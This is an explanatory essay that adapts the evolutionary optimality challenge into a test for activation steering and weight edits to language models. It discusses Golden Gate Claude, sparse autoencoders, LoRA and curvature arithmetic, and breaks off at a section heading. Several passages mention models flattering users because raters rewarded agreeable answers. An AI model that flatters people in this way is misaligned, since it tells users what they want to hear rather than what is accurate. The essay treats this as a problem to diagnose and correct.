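# Why hasn't training already done it? A test for edits to a model's internals

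## The evolutionary question and what it means to edit a trained model

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its behavior depends on billions of stored numbers, which an automatic training process has adjusted to improve its predictions and answers. Researchers can also edit a finished model, either by overwriting a few of these numbers or by leaving them unchanged and altering the intermediate results the program computes as it runs. People have tried such edits as a way to make a model more truthful, or less inclined to flatter, that takes little computation and no further training.

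An easy improvement of this kind should make us somewhat suspicious. Training is a long search for changes that make a model better, so we would expect it to have already found a small adjustment that works. If it did not, the adjustment may have a drawback that the editor has not noticed.

The same suspicion is familiar in medicine, where the search is natural selection. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned it into a test for proposals to enhance human beings. One can adapt the test to model edits by replacing evolution with training.

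### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg define an enhancement as an intervention that raises a bodily function above its normal healthy level, or adds a capacity that people lack, such as a sense for magnetic fields. Such an enhancement may be worthless (they mention sweat glands that produce more sweat), or its side effects may outweigh its benefits. Their test, the evolutionary optimality challenge, is one question: if the intervention would be an enhancement, why have humans not already evolved that way?

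*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) keeps the question, specifies that the enhancement should be beneficial, and renames two of the acceptable answers. Both versions compare evolution to an engineer of superhuman skill. The comparison is useful even to readers who don't believe it, because the places where it fails are where a much less skilled human engineer might still do better.

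One such place is a change in circumstances, which Bostrom and colleagues call altered tradeoffs. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborns its share of metabolism is around 60%. For ancestors who were often short of food, the extra energy needed by a bigger or busier brain could easily have outweighed the benefits. Most people in rich countries can now easily get the extra calories. So if someone found a safe way to prolong brain growth a little in infancy, we would have a good explanation of why evolution had not supplied it, and that reason would no longer apply. The same argument doesn't work for drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy. Its other functions are poorly understood, so nobody can say with confidence which tradeoff the drugs would upset.

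The second acceptable answer is evolutionary incapacity, meaning that the trait would have helped but natural selection could not produce it. Bostrom and colleagues offer the appendix as a possible case. It does little for its owner, and before surgery and antibiotics an infected one could kill, so people might have been better off without it. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so each step toward having none would have made things worse, and natural selection does not favor harmful changes for the sake of a later benefit. A surgeon can remove the organ in a single step. An obstacle on one evolutionary route is weak evidence of incapacity if evolution could have reached the same result by another.

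Contraceptives illustrate the remaining answer, value discordance. Natural selection favors whatever leaves more descendants, and an ability to turn fertility off at will would have left fewer. People who want to choose when to have children are judging by a different standard, so they can improve on their biology by that standard. Bostrom and colleagues ask for more than the observation that human wishes and reproductive fitness differ. Anyone who gives this answer should be able to name the effect that would have lowered fitness and be willing to accept it. With contraceptives, the effect is having fewer children, which is the purpose of taking them. With a pill that improved memory, the effect might be anything, and a person who could not guess what it was would have reason to worry.

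If the evolutionary question has no good answer, how much to worry depends on why. If the biology is too obscure to tell why the trait is missing, Bostrom and colleagues recommend caution and watching for subtle side effects, though they allow that a good record in actual use can override this recommendation. If the biology is fairly clear and none of the answers fits, they take that as a strong reason to expect the intervention to fail or backfire. A good answer removes one special reason for pessimism but doesn't show that the intervention works, and they intend the test to supplement clinical trials.

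### A mouse with a better memory

A strain of laboratory mice illustrates the risk of making a change without answering this challenge. Joe Tsien's group at Princeton engineered mice to make extra NR2B, part of a receptor in the brain, in the forebrain. The receptor detects when two signals reach a nerve cell together, which is thought to be a basic step in forming a memory. *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice* (1999) reported that the mice did better than ordinary ones on a range of learning and memory tests, and concluded that it was feasible to enhance intelligence and memory genetically in mammals. The animals became known as "Doogie" mice, after the child prodigy in a television series.

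The evolutionary question is hard to answer for these mice. A good memory is presumably as useful to a wild mouse as to a laboratory one, so neither a change in circumstances nor a difference between what evolution selects for and what we value explains much. It seems even less likely that evolution was unable to make the change. Zhuo (2009), in *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain*, notes that the newborn brain is rich in NR2B and that other components replace it as the animal matures. Evolution therefore already had a way to supply more NR2B, yet adult mice have less of it, which suggests that having more in adulthood carries some disadvantage.

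Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, found a possible drawback of the extra NR2B. The engineered mice reacted like normal ones in tests of brief, acute pain, but more strongly after injections of either of two substances that cause inflammation. The extra NR2B was present in two forebrain areas involved in pain and absent from the spinal cord, which fits a change in how the brain handles lasting pain. Bostrom and colleagues cite the mice as an example of a hidden drawback, since such sensitivity would probably have been a handicap in the wild.

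Tsien was unconvinced that the mice felt more pain, according to a newspaper report by Rick Weiss that Broderick (2001) passed on to a mailing list in *Analgesics for Algernon*. In the same report, James McGaugh, a neuroscientist at the University of California at Irvine, called the evidence very convincing and remarked that most brain regions are "multipurpose". Even if McGaugh was right, nobody showed that pain is the reason adult mice have less NR2B. The challenge gives grounds to expect a drawback but doesn't identify which one. In this case, more than a year passed before anyone reported one, and the group that did already suspected a link to pain.

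### What training leaves behind

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, the model processes a huge amount of text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program penalizes it according to the probability it gave the token that actually came next. The usual penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is about 1.39 if the model gave the right token a probability of one quarter, about 0.69 if it gave one half, and zero if it was certain.

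The program then calculates, for each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers, also called parameters), whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more text.

After this stage, a model can continue almost any document, but it is an unreliable assistant. Developers therefore train it further on preferred behavior. They give it examples of good answers and have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then adjust the weights to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Many also train on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. The standard of success therefore changes during training, and the finished model is shaped by several standards.

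After training, the weights normally stay fixed. When someone types a question, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, often dozens. Each layer adds something to each list, using the weights and the lists for the other tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. The model computes its activations afresh each time, but uses the same weights for every user and every question.

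A single number in an activation seldom means anything by itself. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that each concept involves many of these numbers and that each number is involved in many concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) worked from the hypothesis that the meaningful units are directions. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in an activation. Researchers call a concept that a model represents this way a feature. A feature is strong in an activation when the activation extends far along the feature's direction.

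A list of three numbers has room for only three directions at right angles to one another, and a fourth must overlap with at least one of them. Lists in real models have thousands of numbers, and spaces that large contain a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles. Templeton and colleagues adopt the further hypothesis that models use these directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, the features can interfere with each other slightly.

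To find the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, the team trained a second and much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rewrite each activation approximately as

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction from a very large stock and each f is the strength of that feature in the text at hand. Training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero. The largest stock held about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were in use on an average token. The map is a partial one. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, which may leave as much as a third outside the listed features, and about 65% of the directions in the largest stock never came into use in a sample of ten million tokens.

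### Steering and weight edits

If concepts are directions, one can try to strengthen a concept by pushing the activations along its direction while the model runs. This is called activation steering, and it does not require a sparse autoencoder. The most common method needs only a set of examples that show the desired behavior and a set that do not.

Suppose a researcher wants a model to be more polite and, for simplicity, that its activations have only three numbers. Two polite replies produce the activations (2, 1, 3) and (4, 1, 1), whose average is (3, 1, 2). Two curt replies produce (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), whose average is (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector, (2, −1, 1). To use it, the researcher multiplies it by a chosen number, the steering strength, and adds the result to the model's activations at one layer, whatever the model is reading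 or writing.

Suppose a new text has the activation (2, 2, 1), and the model has two other features, one for questions with the direction (1, 1, 0) and one for French with the direction (1, 2, 0). In the simplest picture, later layers compute the reading for a feature by multiplying the activation and the direction number by number and adding up the products. Without steering, the reading for questions is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4.

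| Steering strength | Activation after steering | Reading for "question" | Reading for "French" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2, 1) | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1.5, 1.5) | 4.5 | 6 |
| 3 | (8, −1, 4) | 7 | 6 |

The French feature is at right angles to the steering vector, so steering doesn't change its reading at any strength. The question feature overlaps with the vector, so its reading rises in proportion to the strength, although nobody intended to change anything about questions. At a strength of 3, the first number is twice the largest value in any of the examples, and the second is negative, which it never was in the examples. The later layers therefore receive an input unlike those they were trained to handle, and the simple arithmetic can't be used to predict what they will do with it.

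A side effect is any change, welcome or not, that an edit causes in a behavior or ability it wasn't meant to change. A side effect that lowers performance on unrelated tasks is a capability loss. In the toy model, an edit with a small overlap and modest strength has a side effect too slight to matter. How often real edits are like that is an empirical question.

A weight edit changes the model's stored parameters directly, without ordinary further training. The change persists in every later use of the model, whereas steering lasts only while the researcher keeps adding the vector. The best-known weight edits rewrite single facts, such as which city a landmark is in.

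### Golden Gate Claude

Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and to pictures of it. To check that the feature also influenced what the model wrote, they held its strength at ten times the highest value they had observed, which they call clamping. Clamping differs a little from adding a fixed vector, because the size of the change depends on how strong the feature already is. The feature is normally inactive on text unrelated to the bridge, so the two methods have nearly the same effect there.

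When asked about its physical form, the unedited model ordinarily answered that it had none, but with the feature clamped it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic put a version with the feature turned up online for 24 hours, with a notice telling users not to expect "reasonable" responses. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, this version would typically tell a user who asked how to spend $10 to drive across the bridge and pay the toll, and would answer a request for a love story with one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) posted a transcript in which the sixth step of a recipe is to pour warm chocolate over the bridge.

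The edit succeeded as a way to control the model. Anthropic noted that it had neither instructed the model to play a bridge nor trained it on bridge-related text, and called the edit precise and surgical. That description fits the change inside the model, where the researchers altered a single feature out of millions, but not the model's behavior, because the edit spoiled answers about money, fiction and cooking. Some of this spread may come from the kind of overlap shown in the table. The features closest to the bridge's included Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors basketball team and the film *Vertigo*, so a hard push toward the bridge presumably pushed toward these too. The bridge feature also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists interference between imperfectly separated features as one of several possible reasons. But much of the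 damage can be explained without overlap, because a reply that has to mention a bridge has less room to be a good recipe.

It is easy to see why training had not produced Golden Gate Claude, which nobody proposed as an improvement. A model that brings up one bridge everywhere predicts ordinary text badly, and people would seldom prefer its answers to normal ones. It is harder to explain why training has not already produced the effect of an edit that does look like an improvement, such as adding a vector that makes a model more truthful and seems to do nothing else.

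*The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the evolutionary test outside biology, to advice on clear thinking. The post argued that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an instance of it. This worked tolerably well when the instance was a neighbor eaten by a lion, but it works badly when the instance is a news report of a shark attack hundreds of miles away, so statistics could help. The author had also predicted that training people to estimate probabilities would achieve little, but dropped the example after a reader pointed out that human ancestors were under hardly any pressure to state accurate probabilities. The test's reliability therefore depends on how well we know what the original process selected for.

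For language models, that knowledge is in some respects easier to get, because developers choose the training text and write down the loss, though how closely training resembles natural selection is open to argument. The training question asks why, if an edit would improve the model, training did not already produce the same change. The three biological answers have counterparts here. The model may now be used in circumstances unlike those of its training (changed conditions). Training may have been unable to reach the change, or may have stopped too early (limits of training). Or training may have optimized something other than what the editor wants (different aims). An editor who can give none of these answers is in roughly the same position as the makers of the Doogie mice in 1999, who had found a real benefit but could not explain why evolution had not already produced it.

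## The argument by analogy: from natural selection to training

The case for suspecting an easy edit has three premises: training repeatedly moves a model's weights in directions that lower the loss, training could have made the proposed change, and the change would have lowered the loss or improved whatever other score a later stage of training used. If all three were true, training would probably have made the change already. If it hasn't, at least one is probably false.

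An edit may simply be an improvement if training could not have made the change, or stopped before making it. If training could have made the change but didn't, the edit probably worsens the score. That may not matter to an editor who uses the model in new circumstances or wants something other than a good score. But an editor who wants exactly what training rewarded, in the same circumstances, has probably overlooked a drawback.

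The biological form of this argument is older than Bostrom and Sandberg's chapter. In *Algernon's Law*, named after the mouse in the science fiction story *Flowers for Algernon*, Yudkowsky (1996) stated that any simple, major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. A mailing-list post, *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, compared the brain to a computer, which nobody can speed up by doubling the wattage. Someone who adds real resources instead must explain why evolution had not added them. Both texts are about brains. *Cognitive Enhancers* (2018), on the blog Slate Star Codex, reasoned from neural networks to brains, using a network's learning rate (how much it changes after a mistake) to explain what a brain chemical might do. Nobody seems to have published the full test for edits to neural networks, although people who discuss steering have raised parts of it.

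### Three answers and their subtypes

Bostrom and colleagues divide each of their three answers into subtypes. Under value discordance, they distinguish what is good for the individual from what is good for society, and someone who edits a model might want either. The other subtypes each have a rough counterpart in training.

| Answer | Example in biology | Counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|---|
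| Changed conditions: new resources | Food is plentiful, so a hungrier brain costs less | Computation becomes cheaper, so longer answers cost less |
| Changed conditions: new demands | Office workers need long concentration and seldom meet predators | A model trained mainly for conversation now works for hours on a program |
| Limits of training: fundamental inability | No animal could grow a titanium skeleton | No amount of training on old text teaches a model yesterday's news |
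| Limits of training: local optimum | A smaller appendix is worse than a large one, though none might be best | Every small change to the weights raises the loss, though a large one would lower it |
| Limits of training: lag | Only about 35% of the world's adults can digest milk sugar | Training stops before the model has fully learned a rare behavior |
| Different aims | Contraceptives reduce the number of descendants | Raters preferred flattering answers, and the editor wants frank ones |

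An editor who says training was stuck in a local optimum is predicting that a weak dose of the steering vector will make the model worse by training's standard and that only a strong dose will make it better. If a weak dose helps by that standard, training was not stuck in that direction, and the editor needs another explanation.

Training as a whole might still get stuck. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay, proposes that a very different training schedule could move models to a region of possible weights where they generalize much better. The models would perform poorly until near the end, as expected if worse models lie between that region and the one ordinary training reaches. If so, that would explain why training misses a wholesale reorganization of the weights, but adding one vector at one layer is a much smaller change.

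Evolution can also get stuck because one gene has both good and bad effects. Bostrom and colleagues mention a variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E that makes childhood diarrhea less common but raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease later. They suggest that people might one day have the variant in early life and silence it afterward. Superposition creates a similar problem in models, because strengthening one feature can disturb others whose directions overlap with it. An editor could similarly steer only on texts where the benefit outweighs the disturbance. But training can also teach a model to treat different texts differently, so the editor would have to explain why the model had not learned this distinction.

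Lag is a more plausible explanation, at least for behaviors that seldom matter. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it, or roughly 200,000 years for humans. The corresponding problem in training is dilution, since each update averages over many examples and a behavior that matters in only one of 10,000 has little influence. Developers may also have added the relevant examples only in a brief final stage. The editor can test for lag too. If lag is the explanation, more training of the same kind should keep moving the model toward the behavior, so leveling off would rule it out.

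If the editor's aims differ from those of training, the editor has to name the effect that training penalized and be willing to accept it. Bostrom and colleagues consider a hypothetical drug that increases compassion. More compassion would presumably have lowered an individual's fitness, because compassionate people spare their enemies and help others without return. Those same effects make the drug attractive to everyone else. A vector against flattery might pass the test in the same way, if the model flatters because raters gave higher marks to answers that agreed with them. The editor would then expect lower ratings and accept them. If raters had no such preference, this explanation fails, and the vector may also cause an unwelcome change that nobody has thought of.

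### Why training could have learned a fixed vector

People who steer models may be tempted to say that training had no way to do what they are doing, since training changes weights and steering changes activations. For the usual kind of steering, which adds the same vector to every activation, this is rarely a good answer. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write the output of a steered layer as

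output = Wh + b + mv

where h is the layer's input, W its table of weights, b a fixed list of numbers called the bias, v the steering vector and m the steering strength. The layer would produce exactly the same output without steering if its bias were b + mv. In a layer that has a bias, then, training could have made the change simply by adjusting it.

Many models leave out most biases, but training can come close to the same result through the weights. A popular way to train a model further at low cost is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves W alone and trains a small addition to it. In the smallest version, a rank-one update, the addition consists of two vectors, r and a, and the output becomes

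output = Wh + (r · h)a

The product r · h is a single number that measures how far the input extends along r. The update therefore always pushes the output along a, and only the size of the push depends on the input. If r · h were the same for all inputs, the push would be constant and the rank-one update would be a steering vector.

Language models contain a few numbers that are nearly constant in this way. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a very few of the numbers in a model's activations are far larger than the rest, sometimes by a factor of 100,000, and stay about the same whatever the text. Suppose that one number in h always lies between 94 and 106. Let r be 0.01 at that position and zero elsewhere, so that r · h lies between 0.94 and 1.06. With a = (2, −1, 1), the update adds the politeness vector from the earlier example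 at a strength always within 6% of 1.

This trick is less direct in real models. In LLaMA2-7B, the model that Sun and colleagues illustrate, the huge numbers appear only on the starting token and on the first period or line break, so an update that uses them would act only there. However, later tokens draw on those special tokens through attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), the special tokens' contribution is nearly identical from one token to the next, so it works as a bias. A small change to the weights that attention applies to the special tokens could therefore give all later tokens nearly the same push. Models seem to have learned this substitute for a bias without anyone designing it.

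In several experiments, training has produced constant offsets. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained LoRA updates on tasks such as always choosing the riskier of two options. For each task, they looked at what a single-layer update added to the model's activations on 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. On most tasks, nearly all the additions lay along a single line. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves a bias in the activations strong enough to show up on the first few tokens of random text.

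Researchers can also restrict training to such offsets. The post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes freezing a model that had only learned to continue text and training one vector per layer, after which the model behaved like an assistant. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, did the same with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems. On grade-school problems, the vectors raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 66% to 87%, as did training all the weights. The version of Llama that had no training as an assistant started at about 1% and reached 70% with the vectors and 76% with full training. Some of this version's gain may just be learning to put the answer in the required box, since the scoring program gave no credit otherwise.

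Lag, one of the limits of training, is a reasonable explanation for why training had not already produced these gains. The model had not yet had this much practice on this kind of problem, and the vectors came from giving it that practice. An editor who computes a vector from a few dozen contrasting examples, without training, cannot assume that the same explanation applies.

A fixed vector can't do everything that a weight update can. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small changes to weights and activations in the part of a layer that processes each token separately. To a first approximation, which ignores effects that grow with the square of the change, altering this part's input has the same kinds of effect as altering its weights, except those in its last table. Altering the output instead can also match changes to that table. These activation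 changes vary with the input, so they are more flexible than a fixed vector, but even they can't match every weight update. A layer adds its result to the activation it received. Changing the weights changes only the result, while steering after the addition changes the sum, so each method can produce some outcomes that the other can't.

Training would not necessarily find the particular vector an editor has in mind. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same task several times from different random starting points, and the results had little in common with one another or with the vector computed by subtracting averages. Apparently many different vectors have similar effects. As with evolution, an obstacle on one route proves little if another was open, so what matters is whether training could have produced the behavior.

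If training set these offsets well, a model should be most capable when nobody steers it. Xu and colleagues found roughly this in two models. Utility, their term for the ability to write coherent and relevant text in the requested format, generally peaked near a steering strength of zero, whether they used vectors, LoRA or direct changes to the weights. They measured utility by the probability that the model gave to a pair of prepared answers, which is a narrow measure of ability.

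### Information that training lacked, and the option of more training

Fundamental inability is a better answer when an edit uses information that wasn't available during training. Suppose that half of a model's users want answers of about 100 words and half want 300, that the model can't tell them apart, and that the penalty is the square of the error. Training would settle on 200 words, which gives a penalty of 10,000 for every user. A company then builds a product on the model and knows that all its customers want short answers. It can reduce their penalty to zero by shifting the length to 100 words. The penalty for users who want long answers would rise to 40,000, but the company has no such users.

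Training on the original mixture of users could not have produced the shift, however long it ran. That fully explains why training hadn't already done it, so the company's success is not evidence of a hidden drawback. But training could have taught the model to adapt when someone describes the user, so a sentence in the prompt might work as well as a vector.

Another objection to adjusting activations by a rule of thumb is that the company could instead train the model further, with better data or a different reward. This objection is about training that the editor could do now, whereas the training question is about training that has already happened. One reply is that a trained model has learned many concepts, and some changes are easier to express in those concepts than in examples. Someone who has found a feature for hedging can turn it down without writing thousands of pairs of answers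 that differ only in hedging. Training also doesn't always produce the intended behavior.

This reply suits features from a sparse autoencoder better than vectors computed from contrasting examples, because anyone who has such examples could train on them. Even then, a vector has far fewer adjustable numbers than a full set of weights, so it is less able to fit accidental details of the examples. Wang and colleagues saw something similar on two of their tasks. When they trained LoRA updates in all layers, the model learned almost nothing that carried over to new kinds of question, while an update in a single layer did carry over. They think the smaller update avoided overfitting. Overfitting is a limit of training with no close counterpart in Bostrom and colleagues' list, and it applies mainly when examples are few.

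Commenters on *Steering Llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* disagreed about the same point. One was excited that steering had reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) further than Meta's own training of the model had. Another asked how anyone knew that training couldn't do the same. Meta may not have tried very hard, in which case the result is evidence that Meta had different aims or that training hadn't caught up yet, not that training couldn't do it. Someone in the discussion proposed a fair comparison that would use the same examples for both methods and let training change only the layer where the steering vector is added.

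Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes a way to combine the two approaches. It proposes to guide training by examining what the model is learning, rather than writing human preconceptions into the model by hand. The reply about learned concepts explains only why an editor might prefer steering to training. An editor who relies on it still has to explain why training hasn't already produced the behavior.

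### Where the comparison fails

Natural selection filters variants that arise by chance, and a mutation with a small benefit can easily disappear through bad luck. Training uses gradient descent, which calculates which way is downhill, so it can follow a faint slope in a direction that a random search would be unlikely to try. Training is therefore less likely than evolution to have missed a small, smooth improvement.

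In another respect, evolution is stricter than training. It acts on whole lives, so a harm that appears only after years can still count against a trait. Training mostly scores single tokens, answers or tasks, so an edit could improve every score that training used and still do harm over months of use. Asking why training hasn't already made the edit would not reveal such harm.

Quintin Pope rejects the comparison more thoroughly in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He disputes the prediction that AI systems will suddenly leap ahead in ability, as humans did, while the methods for keeping them safe fail. He argues that evolution mostly shaped a learning process. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and death then erases the results, except for what culture passes on. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*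 similarly says that evolution supplied reflexes and intermediate rewards, such as the pleasure of food and play, and left much of the rest to learning. AI developers, by contrast, train the network's contents directly and keep them. Pope concludes that once we know what caused the human leap, and that AI development lacks that mechanism, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI.

This criticism doesn't defeat the training question, because the question's premises are about what gradient descent does and don't use evolution as evidence. But Pope's distinction does affect where the question is strongest. Training adjusts the weights directly, over a huge number of steps, so the question is a serious challenge to any proposal to improve on them. It is a much weaker challenge to proposals to change the number of layers or other design features, because engineers choose those by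 comparing far fewer alternatives.

Pope's distinction also makes changed conditions a stronger answer for models than for people, at least with learned behavior. He points out that nobody trained modern humans in the ancestral environment and then moved them to a new one, since each person learns in the environment of their own time. But a language model with fixed weights carries what it learned in training into new conditions.

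In *Breaking evolution's chains* (2011), the philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan object to the biological test itself. They accuse it of "strong adaptationism", roughly the view that natural selection has made organisms close to optimal. They add that knowing why a trait evolved is an indirect and possibly misleading guide to what will happen if we change it, and recommend looking at causes and effects in the developing organism instead. But they find a "kernel of truth" in appeals to the wisdom of nature, and they too want cautionary rules for genetic modification.

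Bostrom and colleagues reply that their test does not assume evolution is optimal, because it directs attention to where evolution falls short. Someone who overrates evolution will raise too many false alarms. But if even that person finds a good answer to why evolution hasn't already produced some enhancement, we should be more confident that the enhancement is safe. This reply answers the charge of adaptationism but mostly leaves the complaint about indirect evidence unanswered, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that a complete understanding of the mechanisms would make their test unnecessary.

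The complaint has more force for models than in medicine, because researchers can run an edited copy of a model on thousands of questions and then delete it, which nobody can do with a person. When such measurements exist, they should outweigh any argument from how the model came about. But they can't cover every behavior, and the training question helps researchers decide which behaviors to measure.

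### Applying the test to a vector that shortens answers

Bostrom and colleagues consider four cases. Someone trying to explain why a trait is missing may find no plausible explanation, a discouraging one, an encouraging one, or several plausible explanations that conflict. One can turn these cases into a procedure for model edits.

1. Separate the behavior from the means. Bostrom and Sandberg write each proposed enhancement as a pair consisting of an intervention and the trait it should produce. Ask why the model lacks the behavior, however anyone might produce it.
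2. Go through the stages of training and list each plausible reason why the model did not learn the behavior.
3. Work out what each reason implies for the planned use. Look for a cost that the editor would also regard as a cost.
4. If no reason is plausible, proceed slowly and look widely for side effects. If every plausible reason implies such a cost, expect the edit to fail. If none does, test the edit as one would test any other change. If the reasons disagree, find out which is true or weigh the risk.

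Imagine that a company finds its customer service assistant's answers too long. It computes a steering vector from examples of short and long answers and adds it to the model's activations. The average answer falls from 300 words to 180, and the first customers seem pleased.

The trait is brevity, which training could have produced in many ways. Raters could have preferred shorter answers, or developers could have subtracted points for length. This rules out fundamental inability as an explanation. We can also rule out a local optimum if applying the vector weakly already makes answers slightly shorter and pleases customers slightly more. Three explanations remain plausible.

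Raters may have taken length as a sign of effort and given long answers higher marks than they deserved. That would be a case of different aims. With the vector, answers would get lower marks from such raters, which the company can accept.

The developers may have been serving a mix of users, many of whom wanted detail, while the company's customers read on their phones. In that case the company has information about its customers that training didn't take into account, so again there is no reason to expect trouble.

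But the model may also need the length. It produces each token with a limited amount of computation, and writing out intermediate steps lets it use the results of earlier steps in later ones. If training favored long answers because they were more often correct, the vector will cause mistakes in refunds and delivery dates. The company would want to avoid those mistakes too, so this explanation counts against the edit.

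Since the explanations conflict, Bostrom and colleagues would have the company either gather more information or use decision theory. Suppose the company gives the harmless explanations a combined probability of 70% and the harmful one 30%. It values the vector at +1 per answer if the vector is harmless and at −5 if it causes mistakes. The expected value is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so the company should not use the vector yet. With these values, the vector is worth using only if the harmful explanation has a probability below one in six.

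The company can test the explanations by running a few hundred simple questions, such as opening hours, and a few hundred that take several steps, such as a partial refund on a discounted order, with and without the vector. If the model needs the length, the vector should lower accuracy only on the questions that take several steps. If raters merely liked long answers, accuracy should hold up on both kinds. Suppose that it does, and the probability of the harmful explanation drops to 5%. The expected value becomes 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.7, and the company can go on to ordinary testing, which should include checking whether the shorter answers leave out warnings. If accuracy falls only on the questions that take several steps, the company can switch the vector off for those.

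## Mathematical results: when an improvement must cost something

In the example of the assistant with long answers, the decision depended on a guess about how likely the harmful explanation was. For small edits to a well-trained model, calculus removes some of the guesswork by relating how much an edit makes worse to how much it improves.

### A small edit at a minimum

Picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each position is a possible setting of the weights. Suppose that training has brought the model to a minimum, the lowest point of a valley. Let d be an edit, meaning the list of changes it makes to the weights. The ground at a minimum is level, so the slope adds nothing to the cost of a small step. Only the curvature matters:

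cost ≈ ½ d · Hd

Here H is a table of curvatures, which records how quickly the ground steepens in each direction. The editor wants more of some other behavior, such as politeness. Training had no reason to push politeness to its maximum, so politeness generally has a slope, g, at the current weights:

gain ≈ g · d

The gain is proportional to the edit's size and the harm to its square, so an edit a tenth as large brings a tenth of the gain and a hundredth of the harm. Anyone who values politeness even slightly can therefore find an edit small enough to be worth making. The same algebra applies to steering, because adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias.

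The direction of the edit matters as much as its size. In a model with only two weights, for example, the valley might be gentle along the first (curvature 1) and steep along the second (curvature 100). Raising either weight increases politeness at the same rate, so g = (1, 1). The editor wants to increase politeness by 0.1.

| Edit | Change to the weights | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along g | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.126 |
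| Cheapest | (0.099, 0.001) | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The obvious edit moves both weights equally and raises the loss by ½ × (1 × 0.05² + 100 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.126, nearly all of it from the steep direction. The edit that raises the loss least divides each part of g by the curvature in that direction, so it moves almost only the first weight. In general, this edit is proportional to H⁻¹g, and using it to get a gain of G raises the loss by G² / (2 g · H⁻¹g), which is 0.01 / 2.02 ≈ 0.005 here. If the editor would accept 0.1 units of loss for each unit of politeness, the most they would accept for this gain is 0.01. The best edit raises the loss by about half that limit, and the obvious one by more than twelve times the limit. A large loss increase from one steering vector therefore doesn't show that every way of producing the behavior would raise the loss that much.

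*FishBack* (2026) reaches the same formula for steering. The examples that define a concept yield a direction for detecting it, and multiplying that direction by the inverse of a table like H gives the best direction for steering. Ordinary steering skips the multiplication, which amounts to assuming that the landscape curves equally in all directions.

A minimum alone does not guarantee that every gain raises the loss. If the first curvature in the example were 0 instead of 1, the edit (0.1, 0) would bring the full gain without raising the loss, at least to this level of approximation.

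### When the gain is free, and when there is none

Now suppose the model is not quite at a minimum, and the loss still falls at a rate of 0.1 as the first weight rises. The edit (0.1, 0) changes the loss by −0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 0.1² = −0.005, so the model becomes more polite and better at its original task. When the loss has any slope, some direction improves both the loss and the behavior, unless the two rise in exactly the same direction. But the gain in behavior available without raising the loss may be tiny, because the effect of the curvature soon outweighs that of the slope as the edit grows.

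Such slopes can arise in several ways. Training may have stopped early. The texts may have changed, leaving the model at a minimum of the loss on its old texts but not on the new ones. Developers also train in stages, so a finished assistant is unlikely to be at the minimum of its original text-prediction loss.

If the editor wants exactly what training rewarded, in the same circumstances, then g is the negative slope of the loss, which is zero at a minimum. An edit there has no gain proportional to its size, only the harm that grows with the square of its size, so no small edit can help. A large edit might help if it reached a lower minimum of the loss.

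An editor who wants something other than a lower training loss is better off, because the harm is to the training loss, which the editor may not care much about. But that loss is usually an average over many skills. At a minimum of the average, the slopes of the losses for the separate skills add up to zero, although each one may be far from zero. Suppose half of the loss comes from legal texts and half from programs. A small edit that lowers the loss on legal texts by 0.02 must raise the loss on programs by about 0.02. Someone who tested the edited model only on legal texts would see the improvement but miss the higher loss on programs.

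### Steering a perfectly trained predictor

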